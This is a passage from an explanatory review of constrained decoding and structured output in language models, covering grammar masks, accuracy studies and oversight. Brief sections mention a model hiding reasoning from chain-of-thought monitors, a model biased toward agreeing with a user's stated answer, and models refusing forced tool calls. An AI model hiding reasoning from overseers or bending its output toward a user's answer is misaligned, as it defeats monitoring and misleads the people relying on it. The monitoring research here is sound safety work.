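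The reasoning in this construction is a structured trace. Each token records the state the machine enters, the symbols it writes and the moves it makes, so a program could replay the steps and check them. A rigid format therefore doesn't have to reduce what a model can compute, as long as it has symbols for the necessary steps and doesn't limit the number of steps. But the grammar alone only ensures that the trace can be parsed, because it accepts the step tokens in any order.

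The positive half of the theorem shows that a suitable model exists, but not that training will produce one. The negative half applies only when the set of allowed outputs is finite, so it doesn't cover a JSON object with an unlimited "reasoning" string. It does cover Kurt's schema for Last Letter, which capped the length of the reasoning. But Last Letter takes only a few steps, and a cap matters when problems keep growing while the space for reasoning stays fixed.

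Nor is the mask essential to the argument. A prompt that gets a model to answer immediately leaves it with the same single pass.

### Switching the mask on and off

CRANE is also the name of a decoding algorithm. The model writes freely until it produces a start marker, `<<`. From there the software masks every token that would break the grammar, and when the model writes the end marker, `>>`, the mask comes off again. The prompt teaches the markers through worked examples. With letters in place of the numbers, an output for Maya's problem might run:

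> Maya buys <<p * n>> pens. She gives away g, which leaves <<p * n - g>>. The final answer is <<p * n - g>>.

This is a partly structured trace, because an algebra program could check only the marked expressions.

Banerjee and colleagues tested CRANE on GSM-Symbolic, a version of GSM8K in which variables replace the names and numbers. The model must give a formula, and a solver checks whether it is equivalent to the reference. The table gives the percentage of correct formulas for five of the nine models.

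| Model | Answer only | Answer only, masked | Free reasoning | CRANE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27 | 29 | 29 | 38 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 42 | 42 | 42 | 45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21 | 26 | 30 | 33 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 12 | 13 | 21 | 31 |
| QwQ-32B | 37 | 38 | 43 | 46 |

The masked answers averaged only 17 to 36 tokens, so they contained almost no reasoning. Across the nine models, masking changed the answer-only score by between −1 and +5 points, which fits the view that missing reasoning is what lowers scores. But free reasoning beat masked answers by only 0 to 8 points, so these results only weakly support the theorem. CRANE added another 2 to 10 points over free reasoning. Some of that gain probably came from better syntax, since the share of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's formulas that parsed rose from 82% to 94%.

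Four of the nine models, including QwQ-32B, are reasoning models, but a limit of 600 new tokens left them little room for their usual long thinking. The experiment therefore shows little about how a grammar would affect such thinking.

The second test used FOLIO, a set of 203 logic problems that the model translates into formulas for a theorem prover. Here the fully masked baseline used a grammar that allowed reasoning inside comments, and it beat free reasoning on all three models. On Llama-3.1-8B, the baseline scored 39.4%, free reasoning 32.0%, and CRANE 46.3%. Only 57% of Llama's freely written translations compiled, compared with 86% under the full grammar. A grammar that covers the whole output can therefore improve accuracy if it leaves a place for reasoning and the task demands strict syntax.

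Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Constraining*, object that CRANE's grammar still interferes with reasoning, for instance because it lacks a rounding function that some of the problems need. Their method, In-Writing, leaves all the reasoning unconstrained and switches the mask on once, when the model produces a trigger token. The model then writes its answer as JSON.

The choice of trigger for the mask greatly affects accuracy. Qwen3.5-9B scored 61.9% on GSM8K when either an opening brace or the end-of-output token switched the mask on, and 93.4% when only the end-of-output token did. A brace can appear in the middle of a calculation, and the mask then cuts the reasoning short. With the end-of-output token alone, the model begins the structured output only when it tries to stop.

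The researchers compared In-Writing with two other ways of extracting an answer from the same visible reasoning, so the differences among the three come entirely from the extraction. On those GSM8K problems, a fixed text pattern scored 89.9% and a second, larger model scored 92.1%. In-Writing usually did best, but on Last Letter, Qwen3-8B scored higher with its whole output in JSON (78.4%) than with In-Writing (74.0%).

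Nguyen and colleagues also report 59% on GSM-Symbolic for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 33% for CRANE. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because they marked their own outputs by hand, treating different division and rounding operators as equivalent, but took CRANE's score from the original paper.

The masked answer can also differ from the one in the trace. In one GSM8K case, the model's prose gave the answer as 0, but the JSON field contained 30. Both were wrong, but someone reading the trace would have expected the software to receive 0.

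### Why a mask cannot hurt an allowed answer

The theorem in *Constrained Decoding*, an October 2026 paper from the same group, applies from the point where In-Writing switches the mask on. The prompt and the finished trace are fixed. Let Y be the correct answer, written as a particular string of tokens s₁ to s_T. Without a mask, the model produces it with probability

P(Y) = p(s₁) × p(s₂) × … × p(s_T),

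where each factor depends on the prompt, the trace and the tokens so far. Let Z₁ be the total probability that the model gives to allowed tokens at the first step, Z₂ the total at the second step after s₁, and so on. The mask divides each p(s) by the Z for that step, so

P_masked(Y) = P(Y) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T).

Every Z is greater than 0 and at most 1, so the product of the Zs is at most 1. Dividing P(Y) by that product cannot give a result smaller than P(Y), and it gives a larger one if the model assigns any probability to a blocked token along the way.

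In the earlier masking table, the model gave 43 a probability of 0.30 and all allowed tokens together 0.40. If it then closes the JSON object with probability 0.80, and the allowed tokens at that step total 0.90, the correct answer has an unmasked probability of 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.24. The product of the Zs is 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36, so the masked probability is 0.24 / 0.36, or about 0.67.

The conclusion also holds when the software always takes the most likely token, as in most of the paper's experiments. If the model's top choices already form an allowed answer, the mask blocks none of them.

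The guarantee depends on the grammar allowing the correct answer in the form the scorer accepts. It fails for a problem that needs rounding if the grammar has no rounding function. It can also fail over minor formatting. Models often wrap JSON in a Markdown code fence, a pair of lines that mark the text as code. If the scorer accepts fenced JSON but the grammar doesn't, the mask removes outputs that would have counted as correct.

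### One mask, two scores

A hypothetical example shows the effect of the scoring rule. Suppose the first token determines whether a response is prose or JSON, and a mask blocks prose.

| Response | Probability without mask | Probability with mask |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, in prose | 0.54 | 0 |
| Wrong, in prose | 0.06 | 0 |
| Correct, in JSON | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Wrong, in JSON | 0.30 | 0.75 |

The two JSON rows add up to 0.40, so the mask divides each by 0.40. Accuracy rises from 0.10 to 0.25 under a scorer that accepts only JSON, as the theorem guarantees, but falls from 0.54 + 0.10 = 0.64 to 0.25 under one that also accepts prose. It falls because the mask makes the same model write JSON every time, and the model is right in 25% of its JSON responses, compared with 90% of its prose responses.

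Let w be the share of responses written in prose, a the accuracy in prose, and b the accuracy in JSON. Before masking, the lenient score is wa + (1 − w)b and the strict score is (1 − w)b. After masking, both scores are b. Masking therefore never lowers the strict score, but it lowers the lenient score whenever the model is more accurate in prose than in JSON.

The last row is the worrying one for an overseer. The mask raises wrong JSON responses from 0.30 to 0.75, and all of them pass the format check. Before the mask, a failed parse at least showed that something had gone wrong.

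This explains part of the disagreement between the studies. Lee and colleagues scored leniently and found a small average loss from enforcement. *Constrained Decoding* counts any output that doesn't parse as wrong, and reports that enforcement helped in almost every case. For Qwen3-8B, enforcement lowered the score by about two points in Lee and colleagues' study, which used harder tasks, but raised it from 56.7% to 90.9% on GSM8K in *Constrained Decoding*.

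The parse rates explain the second result. Without a mask, 62.6% of Qwen3-8B's JSON outputs parsed, and about 91% of those were correct (56.7 / 62.6). With the mask, 99.8% parsed, and again about 91% of those were correct. Llama3-8B shows the same pattern, with about 72% of its parsed outputs correct in both conditions. The mask let the scorer count answers it would otherwise have rejected as unparseable, and there is no sign that it changed the quality of the reasoning.

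To find out whether a format harms reasoning, researchers need the lenient score as well as the strict one.

### Three kinds of constraint

*Constrained Decoding* divides constraints into three types. A format constraint fixes the layout, such as a JSON object whose answer can be any string. A validity constraint also enforces what is known about the answer from the task, such as that it has exactly four letters. A reasoning constraint restricts the trace. The experiments covered eleven open-weight models with thinking mode off, so all the reasoning was in the visible output.

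Format constraints helped a lot when a model often broke the format and hardly at all when it didn't. On Last Letter, with the reasoning inside JSON, Qwen3.5-9B's score rose from 23.1% to 86.7%. When Llama3-8B reasoned in prose and ended with a short JSON answer, the format constraint left its score at 53.6%. Adding the four-letter rule raised it to 71.0%.

In one of these cases, a model correctly listed the last letters as a, a, d and y but then answered "aaday". When the mask enforced the four-letter rule, the model wrote "aady", which agreed with the trace. The gain is real, but it makes a correct final field weaker evidence that the model could have answered correctly unaided.

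The wording of the prompt could matter more than any of this. With its whole output masked to JSON, Qwen3.5-9B averaged 77% on Last Letter across nine prompts for prose from the In-Writing study, with a standard deviation of 27 points. With three prompts for JSON, it averaged 88.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. Matching the prompt to the mask doesn't always help, though. Qwen3-1.7B averaged 45.4% with the prose prompts but 9.8% with the JSON prompts, where it wrote about half as many tokens. The theorem doesn't cover this drop, because it compares masked and unmasked output under the same prompt.

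### Masking one token at a time

A mask that never lowers a correct answer's probability may still raise it less than conditioning on the grammar would. Conditioning, the ideal method, removes the ungrammatical outputs from the model's distribution over complete outputs and rescales the rest, which divides the probability of every remaining output by the same number. Masking divides each output's probability by the product of the Zs along its path, which varies between outputs.

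*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with strings of five binary digits. The grammar accepts 00000 and all sixteen strings that begin with 1. The model gives 0 and 1 equal probability at each position, so without the grammar, every string has probability 1/32. Conditioning on the grammar gives each of the 17 allowed strings probability 1/17.

Under masking, both first digits are allowed, so the model picks 0 half the time. After that the grammar permits only zeros, so the model outputs 00000 with probability 1/2. In the proof, four of this string's five Zs are 1/2, so their product is 1/16, and 1/32 divided by 1/16 is 1/2. For a string such as 10101, every Z is 1, so its probability stays at 1/32. If 10101 is the correct answer, masking doesn't lower its probability, which is consistent with the theorem, but conditioning would have nearly doubled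 it.

*Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced this grammar and tested it on Mixtral-8x7B. When asked for a binary string ending in 1, the model complied about 90% of the time without the mask but only 30% of the time with it. This result doesn't contradict the theorem. Many of the model's unconstrained answers weren't five digits long, so the grammar excluded them, and the mask often led the model to output 00000.

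To condition correctly, the software would have to weight each candidate token w by

p(w) × c(w),

where c(w) is the probability that the model, writing freely, would go on from w to complete a grammatical output. Park and colleagues call c the expected future grammaticality. In the coin-flip example, c is 1/16 after a first 0 and 1 after a first 1, which gives the correct odds of 1 to 16. Ordinary masking replaces c with 1 whenever a grammatical ending exists, however unlikely the model is to write it. Computing c exactly is intractable because it means adding up the probabilities of all possible continuations.

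Their algorithm, ASAp, estimates c from its own samples. It starts as ordinary masking, and after each sample it lowers its estimates of c based on how much probability the mask removed along that path. Park and colleagues proved that the estimates converge to the true values, but convergence can be slow. They drew 2,000 samples for each of 36 problems with Mistral-7B, which had to write short programs and parse trees without reasoning first. On one problem, ASAp produced 1,588 correct samples, while masking produced 12. On another, where ASAp converged slowly, it produced 69 and masking produced 363. Overall, the two methods solved about the same set of problems.

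Later methods try to reduce the computation the correction needs or make it more exact. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) samples from the unmasked model, rejects invalid outputs and avoids dead ends it has already found, which preserves the conditional distribution exactly. Özgü and colleagues train a small predictor of c once for each grammar, using the state of the parser that already computes the mask. On 14 grammars for bit operations, it brought the output distribution four to five times closer to the model's conditional distribution than masking did, at about the same speed. They did not measure whether the answers were right.

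These corrections would not remove the loss in the prose-and-JSON example. The first token decides the format there, and conditioning on the grammar gives 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25, the same as masking. Grammar-aligned decoding restores the model's relative probabilities among allowed outputs, so it cannot help a model that does worse in the required format.

### When the grammar covers the trace

One formula shows how the two theorems fit together. The chance of a correct answer is a sum over all the traces R that the model might write:

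P(correct) = sum over R of P(R) × P(correct answer | R).

In-Writing masks only the answer, so P(R) stays the same. *Constrained Decoding* shows that the second factor cannot fall as long as the grammar allows the correct answer. Banerjee and colleagues show that an answer-only grammar, which removes every trace except the empty one, may leave a model with almost no chance of solving a large problem.

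Requiring typed steps lies between these extremes. The grammar removes some traces, and their probability moves to the ones that remain. *Constrained Decoding* distinguishes three cases. If the grammar excludes every trace that leads to the correct answer, accuracy drops to zero. If it admits only those traces, each followed by its correct answer, accuracy is perfect. Any realistic grammar keeps some good traces and some bad ones, and the paper calls the effect in this case "indeterminate".

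Some invented figures show why. Suppose a model would write prose 70% of the time and typed steps 30% of the time, and is right 80% of the time when it writes prose. If it is right 60% of the time when it writes typed steps, its unconstrained accuracy is 0.56 + 0.18 = 0.74, and a mask that requires typed steps lowers it to 0.60. If it is right 90% of the time when it writes typed steps, its unconstrained accuracy is 0.83, and the same mask raises it to 0.90. Neither theorem determines which case applies to a given model.

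Step-by-step masking adds another risk because a long trace gives the model many chances to enter a dead end like 00000. In free prose, a model that has begun the wrong calculation can write "wait" and start again. If a grammar doesn't allow corrections, a model that has opened a "multiply" step must finish it, even when it would otherwise have assigned most of its probability to starting again.

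The paper's own test of reasoning constraints was mild, requiring only that the visible reasoning begin with "Let's think step by step". This changed accuracy on GSM8K by between −0.3 and +2.5 points. On the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition, Qwen3.5-4B fell from 62.2% to 55.6% while the other three models gained 1 to 2.5 points, with standard deviations of up to about 6 points. Typed steps would rule out most of what a model ordinarily writes, so their effect could be much larger in either direction.

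## Small models and hard problems

Most of the schemas in the experiments so far had one free-text field for reasoning and one for the answer. A trace that software could check step by step would need many more fields. If the model is weak or the problem is hard, filling them in may lower accuracy much more. Two studies from 2026 tested these conditions. Both applied the format to the visible output, and the models did no separate thinking except in one small test.

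### A longer schema

Hengxin Fan tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini for *Capacity, Not Format*. In a 1,774-character JSON prompt, Fan told the model to restate the problem, estimate its difficulty, list the known and unknown values, and describe a strategy and its likely pitfalls. The model then had to list its steps, each with an operation, its inputs, a result and a check, and finish with an overall verification and the final answer. The steps resemble the typed version of Maya's problem, but no program checked them and no grammar enforced the format.

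A prompt that long could change how a model reasons regardless of the format, so Fan wrote a second, 1,280-character prompt asking for the same content in prose under labelled headings. Comparing this prompt with a plain request to think step by step shows the effect of the longer instructions, and comparing it with the JSON prompt shows the effect of the format.

The five benchmarks were GSM8K, the hardest level of the MATH competition problems, logical deduction about seven objects, tracking seven objects through a series of swaps, and graduate-level questions in law, physics and philosophy from MMLU-Pro. On GSM8K, no format made a significant difference to any model. The table gives the percentage of right answers on 100 hard MATH problems, in most cases averaged over three runs.

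| Model | Plain prose | Detailed prose | JSON | XML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 | 89.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 | 58.7 |
| GPT-4o | 56.2 | – | 44.0 | 43.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.3 | 53.7 | 34.3 | 34.3 |

Sonnet scored the same in every format, but Haiku lost 36.2 points in JSON. The longer instructions account for only 8.0 of those points. Haiku lost nearly as many points in XML, so the cause isn't specific to JSON's punctuation.

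Results on the other benchmarks came from single runs. GPT-4o mini lost 24 points on object tracking and 19 on MMLU-Pro. Haiku gained 2 points on MMLU-Pro overall, but it gained 15 on law and lost 13 on physics. Fan suggests that the schema helped with law because it made the model consider each option in turn, whereas physics problems need one continuous derivation.

### Running out of tokens

In the main experiment, Haiku could write at most 2,048 tokens per response. It hit that limit on 49% of the JSON responses and none of the plain ones, and 45 of the 49 truncated responses were wrong. The schema puts the final answer last, so a truncated response doesn't contain one. The scorer then took the last number in the response, which would often have been an intermediate result.

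With a limit of 4,096 tokens, Haiku's JSON score rose to 81.7%. With 8,192 tokens it rose to 84.0%, and only 2% of responses were still too long. The token limit therefore explains 31.5 of the 36.2 points, and truncation may still explain one or two of the remaining 4.7. Haiku's 84.0% is also higher than its 80.7% with the detailed prose prompt, so these results give little sign that JSON itself harmed its reasoning.

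Lee and colleagues also tested Haiku 4.5 on 500 MATH problems of mixed difficulty, with a two-field schema and a limit of 8,192 tokens. Asking for JSON raised its score of 91.8% by about one point.

The token limit also casts doubt on part of Fan's failure analysis, which classified 81 answers that were right in plain prose but wrong in JSON. In 20 of Haiku's 35 failures, the model left out part of the reasoning. Fan suggests that it stopped early to fill in fields, but many of those responses may have run out of tokens instead. An overseer can at least detect truncation easily, because the JSON object never closes.

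GPT-4o mini is a clearer case of harm from the JSON format. None of its responses hit the token limit, and quadrupling the limit only raised its score from 34% to 36%. Its JSON responses were slightly longer than its plain ones (a median of 852 tokens against 752), but much of that text was restatements and checks that the schema required, so the model had probably written out less of its working when it reached its answer.

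### Lighter schemas and later ones

Fan also tested four schemas with different amounts of structure. The lightest had only an answer field, and the next added a free-text reasoning field. The third had fields for an approach and a list of steps, each with a calculation and a result, and the fourth was the full schema. These runs were separate from the main ones, so the plain scores differ slightly.

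| Model | Plain prose | Answer only | Reasoning field | List of steps | Full schema |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3 | 91.7 | 95.7 | 93.7 | 93.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0 | 89.7 | 90.3 | 86.0 | 55.3 |
| GPT-4o | 56.3 | 17.0 | 58.7 | 54.3 | 42.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 59.0 | 53.7 | 58.3 | 47.1 | 36.3 |

Adding a reasoning field lowered scores by almost nothing. Requiring a list of steps, the format closest to what a checker would need, lowered GPT-4o mini's score by about 12 points and the other models' scores by at most 2. This is encouraging for structured traces, since a checker would have no use for much of what the full schema adds, such as an estimate of difficulty.

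GPT-4o scored 17% when it followed an instruction to return only an answer. The other models scored far higher with the same schema, perhaps because they wrote out some working anyway.

Sonnet scored 93.0% with the full schema, but only 60% and 63% when Fan repeated the test later. Its scores with plain prose and the lighter schemas held steady. Fan attributes the drop to a change in Anthropic's service and kept the original figure. But a service change that affects only the heaviest format is hard to distinguish from a loss of accuracy caused by the format itself. This makes one of the study's main findings, that Sonnet is immune to such losses, less secure.

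Delaying the structure recovered about 80% of the accuracy Haiku had lost and about 87% of what GPT-4o mini had lost. Fan told the models to solve the problem in ordinary language and then convert the solution to JSON in the same response. Haiku scored 82.0% this way, compared with 54.3% when it filled in the full schema as it reasoned and 89.0% in plain prose. GPT-4o mini scored 56.7%, compared with 37.4% with the full schema and 59.6% in plain prose.

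However, the delayed prompt also used a much smaller schema, with a restatement, a list of steps and an answer. The similar list of steps in the table is a fairer comparison. Haiku scored 86.0% when it wrote that list while reasoning, so the smaller schema alone could explain its recovery. GPT-4o mini scored 47.1% with the list and 56.7% with the delayed prompt, so the timing probably helped the weaker model.

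### Function calls with no reasoning before them

Models usually operate other software through function calls, also known as tool calls. The developer describes a function and a schema for its arguments, and the model writes a call that fills in the arguments. The model can normally decide whether to make a call and can write text first, but the developer can also force it to call a function.

When Fan had GPT-4o mini submit its answers to hard MATH problems through a forced tool call, accuracy fell from 60% to 10%. The model wrote only the call's arguments, with a median of 328 tokens, so any working had to go inside them. It scored 51% in JSON mode, where it could choose its own fields.

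The function itself was not the problem. When GPT-4o mini could choose whether to use the function, it did so on only 8 of the 100 problems and scored 57%. GPT-4o wrote both an explanation and a function call on 70 of the problems and also scored 57%, about the same as in plain prose.

A forced call of this kind serves an overseer poorly. Software can confirm that every argument has the right type, but the overseer has no reasoning to read, and the arguments are much more likely to be wrong.

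According to Anthropic's *Define tools* guide, the API forces a tool call by starting the model's reply for it, so the model gives no explanation first even if the prompt asks for one. Anthropic's most capable models now reject forced calls. Its developer cookbook lists these as Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.1, while Haiku 5.5 accepts forced calls and may think first. Developers can't rely on adding a tool argument to recover the reasoning, because Anthropic warns that this may trigger a refusal, as a reasoning field in JSON output can.

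### Wrong answers in valid schemas

A model can format every field correctly and still fill it with the wrong contents, and small models often do. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) tested two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion, all small enough to run on a phone or laptop. The five simple tasks included two-step arithmetic, Last Letter and object tracking. Ray compared prompting for JSON against constrained decoding under a schema with only an answer field.

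| Measure | JSON requested | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Output fits the schema | 61.5% | 100.0% |
| Answer is right | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Answer is right and usable by software | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Output fits the schema but is wrong | 49.5% | 88.9% |

The strict score in the third row hardly changes, because many of the right answers in the first column were in malformed objects. The last row shows how enforcement hurts an overseer. Without it, over a third of the outputs failed the format check, and most of those were wrong. Enforcement made every output pass, but about nine in ten were wrong, so the check no longer helped the overseer tell right answers from wrong ones.

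Accuracy fell most on arithmetic, from 32.2% to 5.3%. Only a third of the prompted arithmetic outputs fitted the schema, so the models may have been writing out some working that the grammar prevented. In a smaller study of four models, adding a rationale field to the enforced schema raised accuracy from 26.8% to 36.5%, and letting the models reason freely and formatting the answer afterwards raised it to 40.7%. These gains suggest that missing reasoning caused much of the loss.

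The pattern did not hold for every model. SmolLM2 improved by about six points under enforcement because it was so bad at producing JSON unaided. The smallest Qwen model, at 0.5B, lost 11.9 points, less than the 1.5B model (20.0) and a 3B model (15.3).

Ray's calendar test is closer to ordinary use. The 1.5B Qwen model had to turn 200 requests into calls to a calendar function. One user asked for a 30-minute meeting with Leo, and the constrained model produced an object like this one, in which the title, date, time and topic are invented:

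```json
{
  "tool": "create_calendar_event",
  "arguments": {
    "title": "Meeting with Leo",
    "date": "2026-06-12",
    "start_time": "14:00",
    "duration_minutes": 180,
    "attendee": "Leo",
    "topic": "budget"
  }
}
```

The schema accepts 180 because it is a positive whole number of minutes. A calendar program would accept the object and book three hours. A stricter schema could cap meetings at two hours, but it would still accept 60 or 90. To catch the error, a checker would have to compare the number with the user's request, which the object does not contain.

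When Ray asked for JSON without enforcing it, all 200 objects were valid and 91.5% were correct. When a grammar enforced the same structure, all 200 were still valid, but only 48.0% were correct. Of the 104 incorrect objects, 102 had a wrong duration and no other error.

This result is puzzling because the proof in *Constrained Decoding* implies that a mask can't lower accuracy if the grammar allows the right answers the model would have written anyway, and the model was already writing valid objects. Either something else differed between the two runs, or the grammar excluded some objects that the validator had accepted. The second explanation is plausible because a validator accepts fields in any order and with any spacing, while constrained decoding software often fixes both. The errors also fell almost entirely on one numeric field, which suggests a fault in the set-up more than a general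 loss of reasoning ability. The calendar case is therefore good evidence that a valid object can be wrong, but weaker evidence that schemas generally make small models worse at such tasks.

Ray's list of output modes includes a typed trace, in which the model writes its steps in JSON before the answer. The test software could then check the number of steps and their results. But the paper gives no results for this mode, so it doesn't show whether typed steps help or hurt models this small.

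On tasks that need little reasoning, enforcement can make small models more accurate. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested five models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks, such as extracting details from a receipt. Enforcement raised the content score of a 1B Llama model from 0.77 to as much as 0.99. Without enforcement, two of the models wrote prices as text, such as "$4.98". The grammar made them write numbers, which were correct.

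Chavan also found outputs that fit the schema but lacked content the task needed. When asked to search the web and then send an email, the smallest Qwen model wrote only the search call, which the schema allowed because it required at least one call. The 1B Llama model wrote both calls and received a full score, but the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." Requiring a field can lead a weak model to fill it with meaningless text, and the same could happen with a required "verification" field in a trace.

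Other studies also found that enforcing a schema does not ensure correct values. In *STAGE* (2026), which covers turning documents into JSON, a grammar made an untrained Qwen3-4B follow the schema more often but did not make the values more accurate. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) gives examples of function calls where the model picked the wrong one of several values that the schema allowed.

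### Does spare capacity explain the losses?

Fan attributes the losses to a lack of spare capacity. Keeping track of brackets, field names and types uses some of the capacity the model needs to solve the problem, so a model near its limit does one of the two badly. If this is right, losses should be small or absent on easy problems, grow as problems approach the model's limit, and become small again on problems so hard that the model rarely solves them in any format. Heavier schemas should also cause larger losses.

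The main difficulty is measuring spare capacity. Sonnet and Haiku scored almost the same on hard MATH in plain prose, 89.3% and 88.7%, so by that measure their spare capacity was about equal. Yet Haiku lost 36 points and Sonnet lost none. It would be circular to conclude that Haiku had less to spare because it lost more. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini present the same problem, since GPT-4o mini did better in plain prose but lost more than twice as much in JSON.

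One of Fan's two independent measures is how few tokens a model needs. On problems that both models solved, Sonnet used a median of 94 tokens and Haiku 665. But this measure is confounded with the token limit, since a wordy model runs out of tokens sooner. On MMLU-Pro, Sonnet's median was 4 tokens, barely more than the letter of the answer. This is awkward for oversight, because the model that tolerated structure best also wrote the least reasoning to structure.

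The other measure is a model's average score on the remaining hard benchmarks. Across 16 combinations of model and benchmark, models with higher averages tended to lose less in JSON (rank correlation 0.50, p = 0.047). The correlation rises to 0.67 if Haiku's 8,192-token result replaces the original one. But that replacement also shrinks Haiku's loss to 4.7 points, which largely removes the contrast between Sonnet and Haiku. The evidence for the explanation would then come mainly from the two GPT-4o models.

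If the explanation is right, even a very strong model should lose accuracy on hard enough problems. Fan tested this with Claude Opus 4.7 on 133 problems from the AIME competition, and its score fell from 96.2% in plain prose to 91.0% in JSON. It solved 10 problems only in prose and 3 only in JSON, which could easily be chance (p = 0.092). On 198 graduate-level science questions, the loss was 4.0 points (p = 0.17). The two sets together give p = 0.024, but Fan decided to combine them after seeing the results. With thinking turned on, the gap on AIME narrowed to 2.3 points. These results are weak evidence against the finding that the newest closed models lose almost no accuracy when made to use a format. The AIME problems were also not near the limit of the model's ability, since it solved 96.2% of them in prose.

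*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* offers a rival explanation, that the mask itself causes the harm. The distortion at each step is log(1/Z), where Z is again the total probability of the allowed tokens. The Z of 0.40 in Maya's problem gives about 0.9, and a Z of 0.01 would give 4.6. A rigid format can force many unlikely tokens in a row, and the model then continues from text it would rarely have written. Letting the model write a free draft first makes the required tokens more likely, and doing so raised a 1B model's score on GSM8K from 15.2% to 39.0%.

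A draft also gives the model room to reason, so that gain doesn't settle which explanation is right. In one example, the model had to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and put x in an answer field. Under the mask it wrote 27, which is the value of 2x − 1. It had done only half the problem, as one would expect if it had no room to write the remaining steps. After a draft it wrote 14, which is correct. The rival explanation also can't account for Fan's results, because Fan used no mask. It might apply to the calendar case, if the grammar forced a layout that the model would not have chosen.

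A better test would keep the model and schema the same and make only the problem harder. *Constrained Decoding* comes close, with a version of Last Letter that has eight names instead of four. The next table shows how many points higher six of the seven Qwen models scored when they reasoned freely and gave only the answer in JSON, compared with when they reasoned inside JSON. In both cases, the grammar was on and thinking was off.

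| Model | Four names | Eight names |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 6.4 | 18.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.9 | 14.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | −3.2 | 7.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 3.9 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2.4 | 2.8 |

The gap grew for all six models, though negligibly for two, and many of the scores varied by several points between prompts. It shrank for the other four models in that test, including the smallest Qwen model, Qwen3-1.7B, as their scores fell to between 0% and 29%. The spare-capacity explanation also allows for this, since the score of a model that can barely do the task can't fall much further. But an explanation that fits both a growing and a shrinking gap is hard to refute unless someone predicts where each should occur.

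Fan's one usable rule is that structured output is safe when a model scores above 90% without it. A large drop from above 90% would count against the explanation if the model had enough tokens to finish. GPT-4.1 fell from 98.5% to 85.9% on Shuffled Objects, which counts against it unless the format cut the model's outputs short. GPT-4o mini scored exactly 90.0% on Fan's own object-tracking problems without structured output and lost 24 points with it.

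## Reasoning written as typed or executable steps

In most of the experiments so far, the answer didn't have to follow from the written steps. Structure is more useful to overseers if software computes the answer from those steps, because changing a step can then change the answer.

*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) discusses two ways to create this dependence. In program-aided reasoning, the model first defines an algorithm, such as a decision tree, that will produce the answer, and then reasons about the inputs. In task decomposition, one model call splits the task into subtasks, and separate instances solve them, each with only the context it needs.

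Schulz hopes that such structure would make it harder for a model to hide reasoning in innocent-looking text. If the reasoning is written as a program, the visible reasoning has to lead to the same answer as any hidden reasoning. If it is split among several instances of the model, a hidden message has to be in exactly the part of the text that reaches the right instance. But Schulz warns that both methods differ greatly from current training and might reduce performance substantially. It is also unclear whether they would work for general problem solving.

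Researchers tried simple versions of both ideas in 2023, using prompts instead of training.

### Letting an interpreter compute the answer

Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, had a model translate each question into a program with comments. An ordinary interpreter or solver then ran the program. For Maya's problem, the model might write:

```python
# 1. How many pens does Maya buy? (5 packs of 12)
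bought = 5 * 12
# 2. How many are left? (depends on 1; she gives away 17)
left = bought - 17
print(left)
```

With an ordinary trace r for a question q, the model draws its answer a from p(a | q, r), so it can ignore r. Here the model writes r in the same way, but then

a = run(r).

When an interpreter computes the answer, the question can affect it only through the program the model writes. If the program contains `5 * 13`, the interpreter evaluates it to 65, whereas a model writing prose can get the product wrong and then give a final answer that doesn't follow from it. Lyu and colleagues show a prose trace for a GSM8K problem in which the final answer is 0, though 0 appears nowhere in the reasoning.

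With OpenAI's Codex model, their method was also more accurate than ordinary step-by-step prompting on nine of ten datasets. The relative gains averaged 6.3% on maths problems, 3.4% on planning for a kitchen robot, 5.5% on questions that combine several facts, and 21.4% on inferring family relationships. Codex was not a reasoning model, and it wrote the programs in its visible output. Some of the gain probably came from the interpreter, which doesn't make arithmetic mistakes.

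The guarantee of faithfulness covers only the code. The interpreter skips the comments, and in the main experiments nothing forced them to match the code. The model may also supply facts from memory. For example, to decide whether a pear would sink in water, the model recalled the densities of pears and water, and the solver only compared the two numbers.

Execution also doesn't explain why the model chose a particular program, and Lyu and colleagues don't claim to make that stage interpretable. If Maya's teacher had said the answer was 77, a model biased toward agreeing could write `bought + 17`, and the interpreter would print 77. The program would show how the interpreter got 77, but not that the teacher's answer had influenced the program.

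*Logic-LM* (2023), which similarly passes logic problems to a solver, describes its reasoning as faithful only if the model formulates the problem correctly. But a program that misstates the problem still explains the answer it prints, so the last stage is faithful even though the reasoning as a whole is invalid.

### Solving first and programming afterwards

A reasoning model can think at length before it writes the program, so it may already have an answer by then. In *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in three models with fully readable thinking text: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.8-27B. The thinking was free-form, and only the program in the visible output had to follow a formal language.

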